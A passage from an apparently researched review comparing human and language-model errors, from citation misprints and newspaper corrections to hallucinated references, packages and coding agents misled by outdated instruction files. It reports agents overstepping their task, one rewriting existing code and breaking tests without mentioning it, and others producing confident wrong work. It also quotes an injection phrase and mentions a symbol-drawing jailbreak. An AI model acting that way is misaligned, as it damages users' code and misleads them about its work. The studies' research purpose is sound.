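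A link can also keep working after the content of its page has changed. Hata and colleagues downloaded the linked pages twice, ten days apart. The first version of the download page for the program Taskwarrior described the program as a standard part of Cygwin, a set of tools for Windows. The second version stated that Cygwin was no longer supported.

Checking names and links can't reveal that a sentence of ordinary prose has become false. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used language models to read proposed code changes and judge whether each one required a README update. The system checked all 167,580 proposed changes in the history of 20 projects and flagged 1,832 whose authors had not updated the README. In 425 of these cases, somebody edited the README section the system had identified within a month of the change.

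The researchers checked 163 of the 425 by hand. In 25 cases the later edit supplied the missing update, and in another 10 the README was still out of date. Together these are 21.5% of the cases checked, but some projects deliberately update their documents in batches, so only the 10 cases, or 6.1%, are clear oversights. Neither figure measures how often developers forget to update a README, because both are shares of cases that the system had flagged and somebody had later edited. Even the system's best version found only half of the README updates that developers had made.

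### Claims that the cited source does not support

Errors about published papers are easier to date, because the papers rarely change. If an author cites a paper for something it doesn't contain, the citation was wrong when it was written. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way.

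About half of these, 8.0% of the total, were major errors, which usually means the source did not support the claim at all. In one example, authors made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. A typical minor error was to write "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many researchers also count it as an error to cite a review instead of the original research, even if the claim is true.

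The error rate shows no clear change since the 1980s. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) estimated it at 25.4%. The newer review's estimate is lower, at 16.9%, because its method allows for authors citing the same reference several times, which some studies leave out by reporting only how many references they checked. When Baethge and Jergas applied this method to the older studies, they got 17.0%. Results vary so widely between studies that the next one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

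A misquotation does not reveal whether the author misread the source, misremembered it or never opened it.

### What repeated misprints reveal

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless to look for authors who had cited it without consulting it. By late 2002 the paper had about 4,300 citations, and 196 of them contained a misprint in the volume, page number or year. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times, so most of the authors had apparently copied the reference from somebody else's list.

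If 45 authors introduced a misprint and 151 repeated one, authors copied each misprint about 3.4 times on average. People who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so they should copy correct references about as often as incorrect ones. Each reference taken from the original paper therefore leads to about 3.4 copies, so only 23% of references come from the original, which is 45 divided by the total of 196 misprints.

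A fuller model allows for new misprints during copying. If *N* is the number of citations, *T* the number with misprints and *D* the number of different misprints, the share of authors who consulted the original is:

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*)

For the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper this gives 22%. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, extended the method to twelve well-known papers. The formula gave values from 11% to 58%. After running simulations, they concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of citations.

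Critics objected that two people can make the same slip independently. Simkin and Roychowdhury had first dismissed this possibility by claiming that there are 10,000 ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong, but there are only 36. In the later study they count just over fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. If these were equally likely, each would appear about four times among the 196 misprints, but the most common one appeared 78 times. Coincidence therefore can't explain it unless people are far more prone to that slip than to others.

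Other problems change the numbers somewhat. Some authors repeated their own misprints, and allowing for this raises the estimate from 23% to 29%. The citation database also added errors. When Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 of the misprints, they found the correct reference in 16 of the printed articles. Famous papers are also a special case because they appear in so many reference lists. For a paper with only ten citations, the model predicts that about four of the citing authors consulted it.

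Copying a reference doesn't prove that someone hasn't read the paper, and this objection is harder to answer. A physicist might read a paper carefully and then copy the reference from a colleague's article to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they can't rigorously rule this out, but think it simpler to assume that people who copy don't read. Their definition of a "reader" is also generous, because it includes anyone who took the reference from a reliable database, even without opening the paper. The misprints are good evidence of copying, but they don't establish that only about 20% of citing authors read the original.

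Repeated misquotations are better evidence that authors did not check the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study by Hoerman and Nowicke of a passage from a book by Ortega, which Cole and Cole had quoted with three distortions. Of seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, six repeated all three distortions, and the original meaning changed. The sample is tiny, but anyone who had compared the quotation with the book could have seen the differences. The six papers repeated errors from an earlier source, much as a model can repeat errors in its training data.

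### Papers that never existed

Misprinted references can make a dataset appear to contain papers that don't exist. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) report in *Theory of citing* that a physics dataset they had used contained 24,295 apparent papers, of which 5,735 were only misprinted references. These misprints accounted for about 5% of all the citations. A reader who looked one up would find nothing, as with a citation invented by a model, but the misprint usually differed from the correct reference by only a digit or two.

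People have also cited works that did not exist in any form. *GhostCite* (2026) notes that early studies of citation errors had already found such citations. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources are "occasionally even imaginary".

Before language models were widely used, people seem to have rarely cited works that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The share they could not find was fairly stable until late 2022. When they inspected such references by hand, the causes seemed to be formatting problems and works missing from the databases. The share then rose sharply. By August 2025 it was 1.91 percentage points higher than before in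 SSRN, a collection of social science papers, and 0.2 to 0.4 points higher in the three other collections. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to language models. They can't prove this for any single reference, but the timing fits, and the increase was larger in papers whose wording suggested AI use.

For references, the archives do support a difference in how errors arise. People mostly garble references to real papers, while models often invent the paper as well. But authors and journals still had to accept the invented references. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the apparently invented references were still there. An author can't have read a paper that does not exist, so citing one is firmer evidence of citing without reading than any misprint is.

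### Harm, missed errors and what authors knew

Error counts don't measure harm, but Gao and colleagues describe a case where some of the harm is visible. The README of youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, recommended the command `youtube-dl -U` for updates. In February 2023 a change at YouTube broke the program. The developers corrected the code the next day but did not publish a new release, so users who ran the command saw a message that their version from December 2021 was up to date. Over the next three and a half months, 518 of the 670 problem reports concerned the fault the developers had already fixed.

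The missing release was probably at least as much to blame as the README. Readers of other outdated pages may have lost a few minutes, or no time at all. The archives rarely record people who gave up without complaining, or what an AI agent did after reading an outdated instruction file.

The archives also over-represent errors that somebody noticed. For *Are your comments outdated?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a program to recognise outdated code comments. They labelled a comment outdated if developers had changed it together with the code, and up to date if developers had changed only the code. A comment that everybody forgot to change therefore counts as up to date. Newspaper corrections similarly omit mistakes that editors never learned about.

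Gao and colleagues showed a maintainer of the JabRef project four flagged changes that had not led to a matching README edit. The maintainer agreed that two of them should have led to one. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a document with no recorded corrections may still be wrong.

The archives also do not record what an author knew. A line in an old README looks the same whether its author tested it, trusted a colleague or pasted it from another project. The version history usually shows who added the line and when, but not whether that person understood it. A repeated misprint suggests that somebody copied the text, but copying a correct line leaves no such sign.

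## Direct comparisons of human and model errors

Archive studies are based on what people published, while most laboratory tests of models use quiz questions, so any difference in the errors may come from the task. Few researchers have sorted human and model errors by the same scheme or given people and models the same questions, but the results of those who have can be used to test a popular account of the difference.

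In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders, a data scientist, argue that model errors differ from human errors in their "weirdness", whatever their frequency or severity. Hospital staff count surgical instruments after an operation, and casinos rotate their dealers, because people err in fairly predictable ways. People's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge, and someone who gets calculus wrong will often answer "I don't know" to other calculus questions. Schneier and Sanders think that models make errors evenly across topics and with full confidence, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They offer examples but no measurements, though researchers can test each claim by measuring model and human errors.

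### Whether model errors cluster

The rate of model errors varies by subject, which suggests that the errors have a pattern. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, checked 400 real chatbot conversations from 2023, each with two questions and two answers. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of all answers but in 60% of those about mathematics and numbers.

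Errors also clustered within conversations. The 251 hallucinated answers came from 163 conversations, so 88 conversations must have contained two. If every answer had the same independent chance of being hallucinated, only about 39 conversations would have contained two. Differences between the chatbots may explain part of the excess, since a weak one would be more likely to get both answers wrong.

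The overall rate is high partly because the models are old and partly because the definition is broad. Ren and colleagues also count answers that don't fit the request. For example, when a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described what amphetamine is, they labelled the answer a hallucination, though it may have been a roundabout refusal. Only 157 of the 800 answers, about 20%, conflicted with the facts.

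Hagar and colleagues found 12 faulty answers among 40 about the proposed TikTok ban, and these often contained several hallucinations. Gemini averaged four per faulty answer, NotebookLM three and ChatGPT 1.5, for a total of about 36. If 36 errors had fallen at random, they would have affected about 24 of the 40 answers. Finding one error in a model's answer is therefore a good reason to look for more, as it is with a colleague's work.

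The claim that model errors don't cluster is therefore wrong as stated, and the theory that they are concentrated on rare facts also predicts clusters. But model errors may cluster where people don't expect them. A person who can summarise a court case can surely count the letters in a word, but DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Readers who judge a question's difficulty by how hard they would find it themselves will sometimes fail to check the answers most likely to be wrong.

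### Whether people admit ignorance and models do not

Models now differ in how often they admit ignorance, so it is wrong to say in general that they never do. In tests by Şenol and colleagues, Claude 5 Sonnet usually abstained or hedged, while GPT-5.4-mini rarely did.

Schneier and Sanders also overestimate how readily people admit ignorance. Their calculus student may say "I don't know" in conversation, but newspapers and manuals seldom print their writers' doubts.

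### Newspaper corrections and hallucinated answers

The most direct comparison of what human and model errors look like comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026). It sorts 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023 into 11 categories.

| Kind of error | What the paper printed, and what was right | Corrections |
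|---|---|---|
| Name | Washington State, for Oregon State | 57 |
| Whole phrase | "imposed sanctions on Deloitte", for "criticized KPMG" | 30 |
| Number of the same length | 30 million yen, for 35 million | 29 |
| Date | June 2020, for June 2021 | 24 |
| Typing conversion | The surname Honda in the wrong characters | 23 |
| Similar word | Sales, for operating profit | 18 |
| Misplaced digit | 2 tons, for 20,000 tons | 15 |
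| Opposite word | Youth employment, for youth unemployment | 14 |
| Unit or period | Per barrel, for per gallon | 11 |
| Other word | Had proposed a budget, for was expected to | 9 |
| Grammar | "11th 1st", for 1 November | 4 |

Typing-conversion errors arise because people type Japanese by entering the sound of a word and choosing among the characters that share it. Digits are also easy to misplace, since leaving out a single character turns 20,000 tons into two tons.

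Iwamoto and colleagues then applied the same scheme to 620 hallucinated answers. They took 245 from JTruthfulQA, a Japanese question set, and 375 from HaluEval, a collection of ChatGPT's hallucinations, choosing questions whose answers are numbers. Typing-conversion errors, misplaced digits and wrong units made up 21% of the newspaper's errors, but the researchers found only one such error in the models' answers. Both the newspaper and the models often replaced a name with another of the same type. For example, the newspaper confused two American states, and models confused Shinzo Abe with another former prime minister.

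Human and model errors differ greatly even when only numerical errors are compared. A third of the newspaper's numerical errors involved a misplaced digit or a wrong unit or period. At that rate, the 375 numerical hallucinations would have included about 123 such errors. Instead, most of the hallucinations gave a different number of the same length.

Those 375 answers are poor evidence. For HaluEval, ChatGPT was instructed to write answers that were wrong but plausible. Someone inventing a believable height for a mountain would pick a number close to the real one, not one ten times too large. The JTruthfulQA answers arose naturally, but the test is a version of an English one that targets common human misconceptions, so it probably over-represents errors inherited from people. Both collections also come from older models.

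The tasks differ too. Reporters copy figures from company reports and type them under time pressure, while the models answered questions. A person in a pub quiz would also be more likely to name the wrong prime minister than to give a weight in the wrong unit. To find out whether models make fewer digit and unit errors, researchers would need to have the models write news articles from the same company reports.

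Corrections are also a small and unusual sample of newspaper errors. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher, found in 2007 that newspapers corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which interviewees identified a factual error. Misspelled names may appear often in corrections partly because the people named complain.

The evidence for a difference in kind is strongest for typing conversions, because a model doesn't use a keyboard and so can't make that slip. It is weaker for digits and units, though the error in `deadline=30000`, where a person confused seconds with milliseconds, belongs to a category that was nearly absent from the models' answers. `max_wait` resembles the swapped names that both people and models produce. The categories describe only what an error looks like, so errors with different causes can fall into the same category. For example, a reporter may write Washington for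 Oregon after mishearing an interview, while a model may make the same swap because both names fit the sentence.

### Which errors are strange

If a strange error is one that is very far from the truth, the newspaper's errors were often stranger than the models'. The newspaper's figure of two tons was wrong by a factor of 10,000, whereas a model that gave the wrong prime minister still gave the name of a prime minister.

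Strange errors of this sort are easier to catch. Iwamoto and colleagues planted artificial errors in Nikkei articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words without looking anything up. It found 39% of them, and 79% of the words it marked were wrong. It did relatively well on errors in units and digits, because many of them produce absurd statements, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 52% on the artificial errors but 17% on 147 real corrections. A check for absurdity would therefore catch some typical human slips but miss most plausible substitutions, whether a person or a model made them.

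Schneier and Sanders have better support if a strange error is one whose cause is hard to imagine. It is easy to imagine how a reporter could leave out a character, but harder to imagine the cause of an error that Ren and colleagues describe. A model was given a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.20 together and the ball costs 20 cents more than the bat. It set up the right equation for the price of the bat, which is 50 cents, but got the simple steps that followed wrong. People often get such puzzles wrong too, but usually by subtracting one number from the other without writing an equation. A person who can write the equation can normally solve it.

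Schneier and Sanders also mention chatbots that told people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza. Google's system had taken this advice from jokes that people wrote, one in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and one on the discussion site Reddit, so the errors were inherited, although they became famous as examples of alien reasoning. The strange part was the system's failure to filter out jokes that most people would have recognised.

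The same essay lists several similarities between human and model errors. Small changes in wording alter both a model's answers and the results of opinion polls. Models tend to guess familiar places such as "America" when the right answer is more obscure, much as people say the first thing that comes to mind. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. The causes may still differ. Researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing words with keyboard symbols, a trick that would not work on a person.

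### The same questions for people and models

Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, gave 178 people in Spain and three language models the same 28 statements about autism, 18 of them myths. They report error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models, which were May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. People did better on social and emotional matters, such as the myth that autistic people have no empathy. Models did better on myths that the medical literature explicitly rejects, such as the idea that screens cause autism. This difference is plausible, because a model learns from what people have written about autism, while a fifth of the participants were close to an autistic person.

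However, the 36.2% does not follow from the paper's own results. On average, about 22% of participants agreed with each myth and 28% failed to agree with each true statement, so their error rate should be about 24%. The researchers may have instead averaged agreement with all the statements, true and false, which gives 37%, close to the published figure. If so, they counted agreement with true statements as an error, and a well-informed model would look worse than an ignorant one. The paper doesn't give the models' results for each statement, so readers can't check this. The paper is weak evidence that models make more errors than people, even for that generation of models.

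Microsoft's much more recent comparison with physicians reached the opposite result. Its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on records of real emergency patients.

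Both studies have a human baseline, which most research on hallucination lacks, and the difference in error rates is large. But the rates alone don't show whether the system and the physicians fail on the same cases. On the hard cases, the system was wrong 17% of the time and the physicians 64%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 11% of cases, and a physician's second opinion would sometimes correct the system's misdiagnosis. If the system failed only where the physicians also failed, both would be wrong in 17% of cases, and the second opinion wouldn't help. The averages are consistent with either possibility, so determining whether the errors differ in kind requires case-by-case results, including the wrong diagnoses that each gave.

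### Generated documentation and encyclopedias

For software manuals, the closest comparison concerns docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers attach to functions. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, took functions from popular Python projects, hid their code, and asked a small model to predict their results from the name, parameters and docstring. The model predicted 58.3% of 480 results correctly with whatever the developers had written, 70.2% with docstrings that a model had generated in one step, and 74.2% with docstrings that the paper's system had repeatedly checked against the code.

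The developers had not necessarily written more falsehoods. In a related sample from the same collection of projects, only 47% of functions had a docstring, so the test often compared a generated description with nothing. When 11 programmers used the two kinds of docstring to edit code, they rated the generated ones more helpful but took about six and a half minutes per task with either kind.

A generated docstring can also pass the test while containing an error. In one example from the paper, a function reads a list of websites allowed to use a service. According to the docstring, if no list exists, the function uses an empty one, "allowing all origins". In the web framework involved, an empty list normally allows no outside websites, so this statement about security looks false. The docstring still passed because the model only had to predict the empty list.

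*DocAgent* (Yang, Simoulin and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to fabrication by checking whether the functions and other components named in generated docstrings existed in the project. When GPT-4o mini saw only the code it was describing, 61% of the names existed. When several AI agents first looked up the related code, 96% did. The same model thus invented names much less often because it had more to read. An engineer who had to document a function without access to the rest of the project would also have to guess.

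Nobody checked human-written docstrings in the same way. The 96% can't be fairly compared with the 3.9% of references that Tan and colleagues found to be outdated in popular projects, because Tan's program can't detect a name that a person made up. The similar figures therefore don't show that the two sources are equally good. In *CIAO* (2026), De Luca, Santilli and colleagues asked 22 developers to review generated descriptions of their own projects, and the developers found them broadly accurate. The developers did not review a human-written description for comparison, so we can't tell whether a colleague would have done better.

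Encyclopedias offer many more pairs of articles on the same subject. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of its 885,279 articles with Wikipedia and found that 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also contained passages identical to Wikipedia's. Both encyclopedias describe an Indian power station as "Commissioned on 1996", a grammatical error that a person presumably made and Grokipedia copied, much as physicists copied misprinted references from one another.

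Triedman, who works part-time for a Wikimedia company, and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's sources were weaker than Wikipedia's. They found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles are much longer and cite more sources, which explains part of the gap, but blacklisted sites also made up a larger share of its citations. More recent versions of Grokipedia seem to rely less directly on Wikipedia's text, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025).

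Neither similarity nor source quality measures accuracy, since a source of any quality can be right or wrong. In 2005 the journal *Nature* sent experts 42 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. The experts found about four errors per Wikipedia article and three per *Britannica* article. The same method would work for Grokipedia.

### Courts, software packages and news

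Errors in real use provide better evidence of harm than laboratory tests do, but they rarely show how often models make errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions in which courts dealt with hallucinated material, including invented cases, false quotations and real cases cited for points they don't support.

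The invented cases look like a new kind of error, since people seldom cited works that didn't exist before language models. The misused cases resemble the quotation errors that medical researchers have made for decades. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, and there is no similar database of lawyers' ordinary citation errors, so the growing total can't show whether AI has made legal citations less accurate overall. AI may partly have replaced misread cases with invented ones, which are easier to expose because anyone can search for them.

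Software packages allow a slightly better comparison. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) examined 576,000 pieces of code written by 16 models. About 20% of the packages the code called for did not exist, and the average was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time, so an attacker can find out which names to register.

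People also request packages by the wrong name. In 2016 a German student, Nikolai Tschacher, uploaded harmless packages under misspelled versions of popular names, and under the names of components built into Python, which need no installation. More than 17,000 computers ran them. His figures count installations and Spracklen's count names in generated code, so comparing them can't show whether people or models err more often. Many human errors are a letter or two away from a real name, whereas most of the names that models invent are not near-misspellings. A program that warns about names similar to popular ones would therefore catch a larger share of the human errors.

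Errors can also pass between models and people. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models recommended a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist under that name, and registered an empty one. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The README of a research project at the Chinese company Alibaba included an instruction to install it. Whether or not that false instruction originally came from a model, a person had published it, and it looked like a correct one.

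The largest audit of AI news answers has the same gap as the court records. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Some assistants still named Francis as pope after his death, the same sort of error as `timeout` in the old manual.

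The journalists did not grade human reporting by the same rules. The nearest baseline is Maier's 2005 study, in which people interviewed for stories in 14 American newspapers found errors in 61% of the stories. That is higher than the 45% for AI assistants, but the two rates don't show which was more accurate, because the checks differed. Maier's sources were checking stories about matters they knew first-hand, and they could object to emphasis as well as facts. The journalists were checking short answers, and could count a missing link as a significant problem. A fair test would have the same journalists grade answers from assistants and reporters to the same questions, without knowing which were which.

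## Experiments in which models rely on outdated documents

The news assistants that still named Francis as pope after his death were repeating what reporters had correctly written for twelve years. Such an error is hard to attribute purely to humans or purely to the model. Researchers have studied these mixed errors most closely in programming, where they can change one line of a document, keep everything else the same, and see what an AI agent does.

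### Instruction files that contradict the code

Coding agents read a project's instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what happens when that file doesn't match the project. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The file prescribed different conventions from those in the existing code. For example, every module might report its progress through Python's logging system while the file prescribed the simpler `print` command.

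Each feature required four or five choices between conventions, such as how to store amounts of money or signal an error. Every kind of choice appeared in both directions across the projects, so an agent's general tendency to add logging, for example, can't explain the results. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, did each task twice under normal conditions and twice with one extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for a total of 320 runs.

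Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the project's file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code named the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. One reply listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project it replaced a type called `Column` with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer find `Column`.

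The extra sentence told agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" wherever code and documentation conflicted, and to report each inconsistency. With it, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Neither agent rewrote existing code. All 160 runs passed the tests, and the agents reported the conflicts in every run.

The agents had some reason to behave as they originally did, because an agent that sees `print` in the rules and logging in the code can't easily tell whether the team has abandoned `print` or has just decided to adopt it. A new employee might also follow the written rule and mention the mismatch, as Claude Code did. The extra sentence could do harm where a team has chosen a new convention but not yet changed its old code, because the agent would spread the old convention. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was supposed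 to be the outdated source.

### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a user message, with a note that the model must follow it exactly. The code reaches the model as tool output, and only when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, because otherwise anyone could take over an agent by writing "ignore your previous instructions" on a web page. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" has the form of a command, but it also describes the code as it was when the line was written. If the code later changes, the line still ranks above tool output even though its description is now false.

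This is plausible and fits the fact that Codex CLI, which adds no such emphatic note, followed the file even more often than Claude Code did. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. An agent told to prefer the code would probably do so whatever its earlier reason for preferring the file. A better test would deliver the same rule as tool output and see whether the agent still followed it. Rank can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and configuration.

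Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, had already found that agents followed a written standard over contradicting code in all 39 trials. They did not determine whether the cause was the document's authority, its form or the order of reading. Agents also chose the better of two practices in 100% of decisions when the standard matched it, in 33% when only the existing code demonstrated it, and in none when the standard required the worse practice. The researchers conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place.

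However, deleting an outdated document can replace an inherited error with a fabrication, depending on the model. In other trials, Mohammadi and colleagues withheld values that the agents needed. Claude Code with an Opus model reported the gap in all eight runs, while Codex CLI with GPT-5 never reported it and produced confident, wrong work each time.

### Commands and folders that no longer exist

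Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took real outdated lines from the instruction files of three active projects. Each line contained a path that had been correct until the developers moved something. One gave a command for running tests, another the folder in which to add a new component, and the third the location of a piece of code. Two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, then fixed bugs in 22 tasks with the line left as it was, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs including repeats.

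| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path, line unchanged | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Folder for new components | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated line and 240 of 244 with the corrected one. By this measure alone, the outdated lines appeared to do no harm.

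The agents did waste some effort. Sonnet used about 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one, though Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory and found no clear difference in the other cases. It is more worrying that the command could fail without reporting an error. The old folder was gone, so the command ran no tests, but the agents had shortened its output by passing it through `tail`, and the computer reported only that `tail` had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repair tested nothing.

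The agents usually found the right path within a few steps, but none repaired the instruction file. In 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent mentioned the mismatch in its final reply, but never proposed a correction. The agents were asked only to fix a bug, so this shows their default behavior, not whether they would correct the file if asked. Programmers on Stack Overflow also often leave obsolete answers uncorrected.

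After the researchers removed the line that mentioned the old component folder, agents still used the folder in 20 runs. No remaining file mentioned it, so the agents guessed it from the structure of the code. The wrong path looked the same whether an agent had guessed it or read it.

### Why the two studies had different outcomes

When a folder has moved, an agent that uses the old path gets an error or an empty result, which it can use to correct itself. It gets no such signal when it follows the wrong convention, because code that uses `print` runs as well as code that uses logging.

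The tasks also differed in whether they needed the outdated line. Every feature in Xu and Wu's projects required the model to choose between following the file and following the code. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' third project, none of the bugs required the file whose listed location was out of date, so that result shows only that an irrelevant line did no harm.

Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. All 17 failing runs in Xu and Wu's experiment came from Codex CLI, which Mehtiyev and colleagues did not test. Claude Code's work passed the tests every time in Xu and Wu's experiment too, but they found a problem in it by comparing the new code with the old.

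In the invented library, an instruction to use `timeout` would behave like the moved folder, and an instruction to write `deadline=30000` would behave like the rule about `print`.

### How many instruction files are outdated

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, examined whether such lines are common by running a program that Tan and colleagues had built for README files on the instruction files of 356 public projects. The program flagged 1.3% of all references as outdated, and 23.0% of the projects had at least one flagged reference. One of the researchers checked 50 flagged references by hand and found that 32 were outdated, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The program also misses any reference added after the first version of the file. Because false alarms raise the count and missed references lower it, Treude and Baltes describe the result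 as a sign that the method works rather than a precise estimate.

Individual cases are easier to confirm. Xu and Wu found that for 24 days an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's repository for Codex CLI contained an instruction to update a deleted document. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of building one large program with agents, reports that outdated documents led the agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

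### Old function names in the model's memory

A model can make the same kind of error without being given a document. Developers often deprecate a function before removing it, meaning they advise against using it and name a replacement. The developers of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, deprecated `torch.gels` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, which they deprecated in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

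Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They took 28,125 pieces of real code that used one or the other, cut each off just before the call, and had seven models continue it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, give the rate of deprecated calls in that study as 25% to 38%. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute these calls to old code in the models' training text and the lack of any information about deprecation when the models answer.

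The test may overstate the problem. About a third of the code samples had originally used the old function, and completion tools are supposed to match the style of the code they continue. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier. People are slow to change as well. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which programmers eventually upgraded only 22% of their outdated calls.

Newer models still have outdated knowledge, but tools often hide it. In *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 worked on 60 programming tasks that required outside software packages, without being told which versions to use. It declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs, or 29%. These included all 30 runs involving GitHub Actions, a service for automating project tasks, where the model had no standard command for looking up versions and wrote them from memory. In one case it chose version 4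 of a common component when version 7 was current. In the other 116 runs, it declared an outdated version 12 times, and never for ordinary Python packages, because the installation tools usually fetched the latest version.

An old version number isn't necessarily an error, since old versions often still work and the agents sometimes chose one deliberately for compatibility. But the test does show that the same model can use outdated or current information depending on whether it looks something up.

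Sharma and colleagues also built a program that checks each package against the official registry and blocks the agent if the package is outdated or doesn't exist. With it, 39 of 42 Opus runs involving outdated packages ended on the latest version. The program can supply the current version of an outdated package, but it can only prompt the agent for a real package if the original was invented.

### What current documents repair

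Current documentation helps models a great deal, but they don't always use it correctly. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes to Python libraries and asked 11 models, all trained before the changes, to write code that used them. With only a short note describing the change, 75% of the answers made some use of the change, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, the figures rose to 93% and 66%. The share of all answers that both used the change and ran therefore rose from roughly 32% to 62%.

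When the models also reasoned about the task and checked their own work, the share of adopted changes that ran rose by about another 11 percentage points. Only about 32 of the 2,970 answers produced this way ignored the change and used the old function. In most of the other failures, the code used the new function incorrectly, for instance with the wrong parameters, some of which may have been old ones. Current documentation therefore removed most of the obvious inherited errors but left many ordinary programming errors. The models tested were small or old, and current ones should do better.

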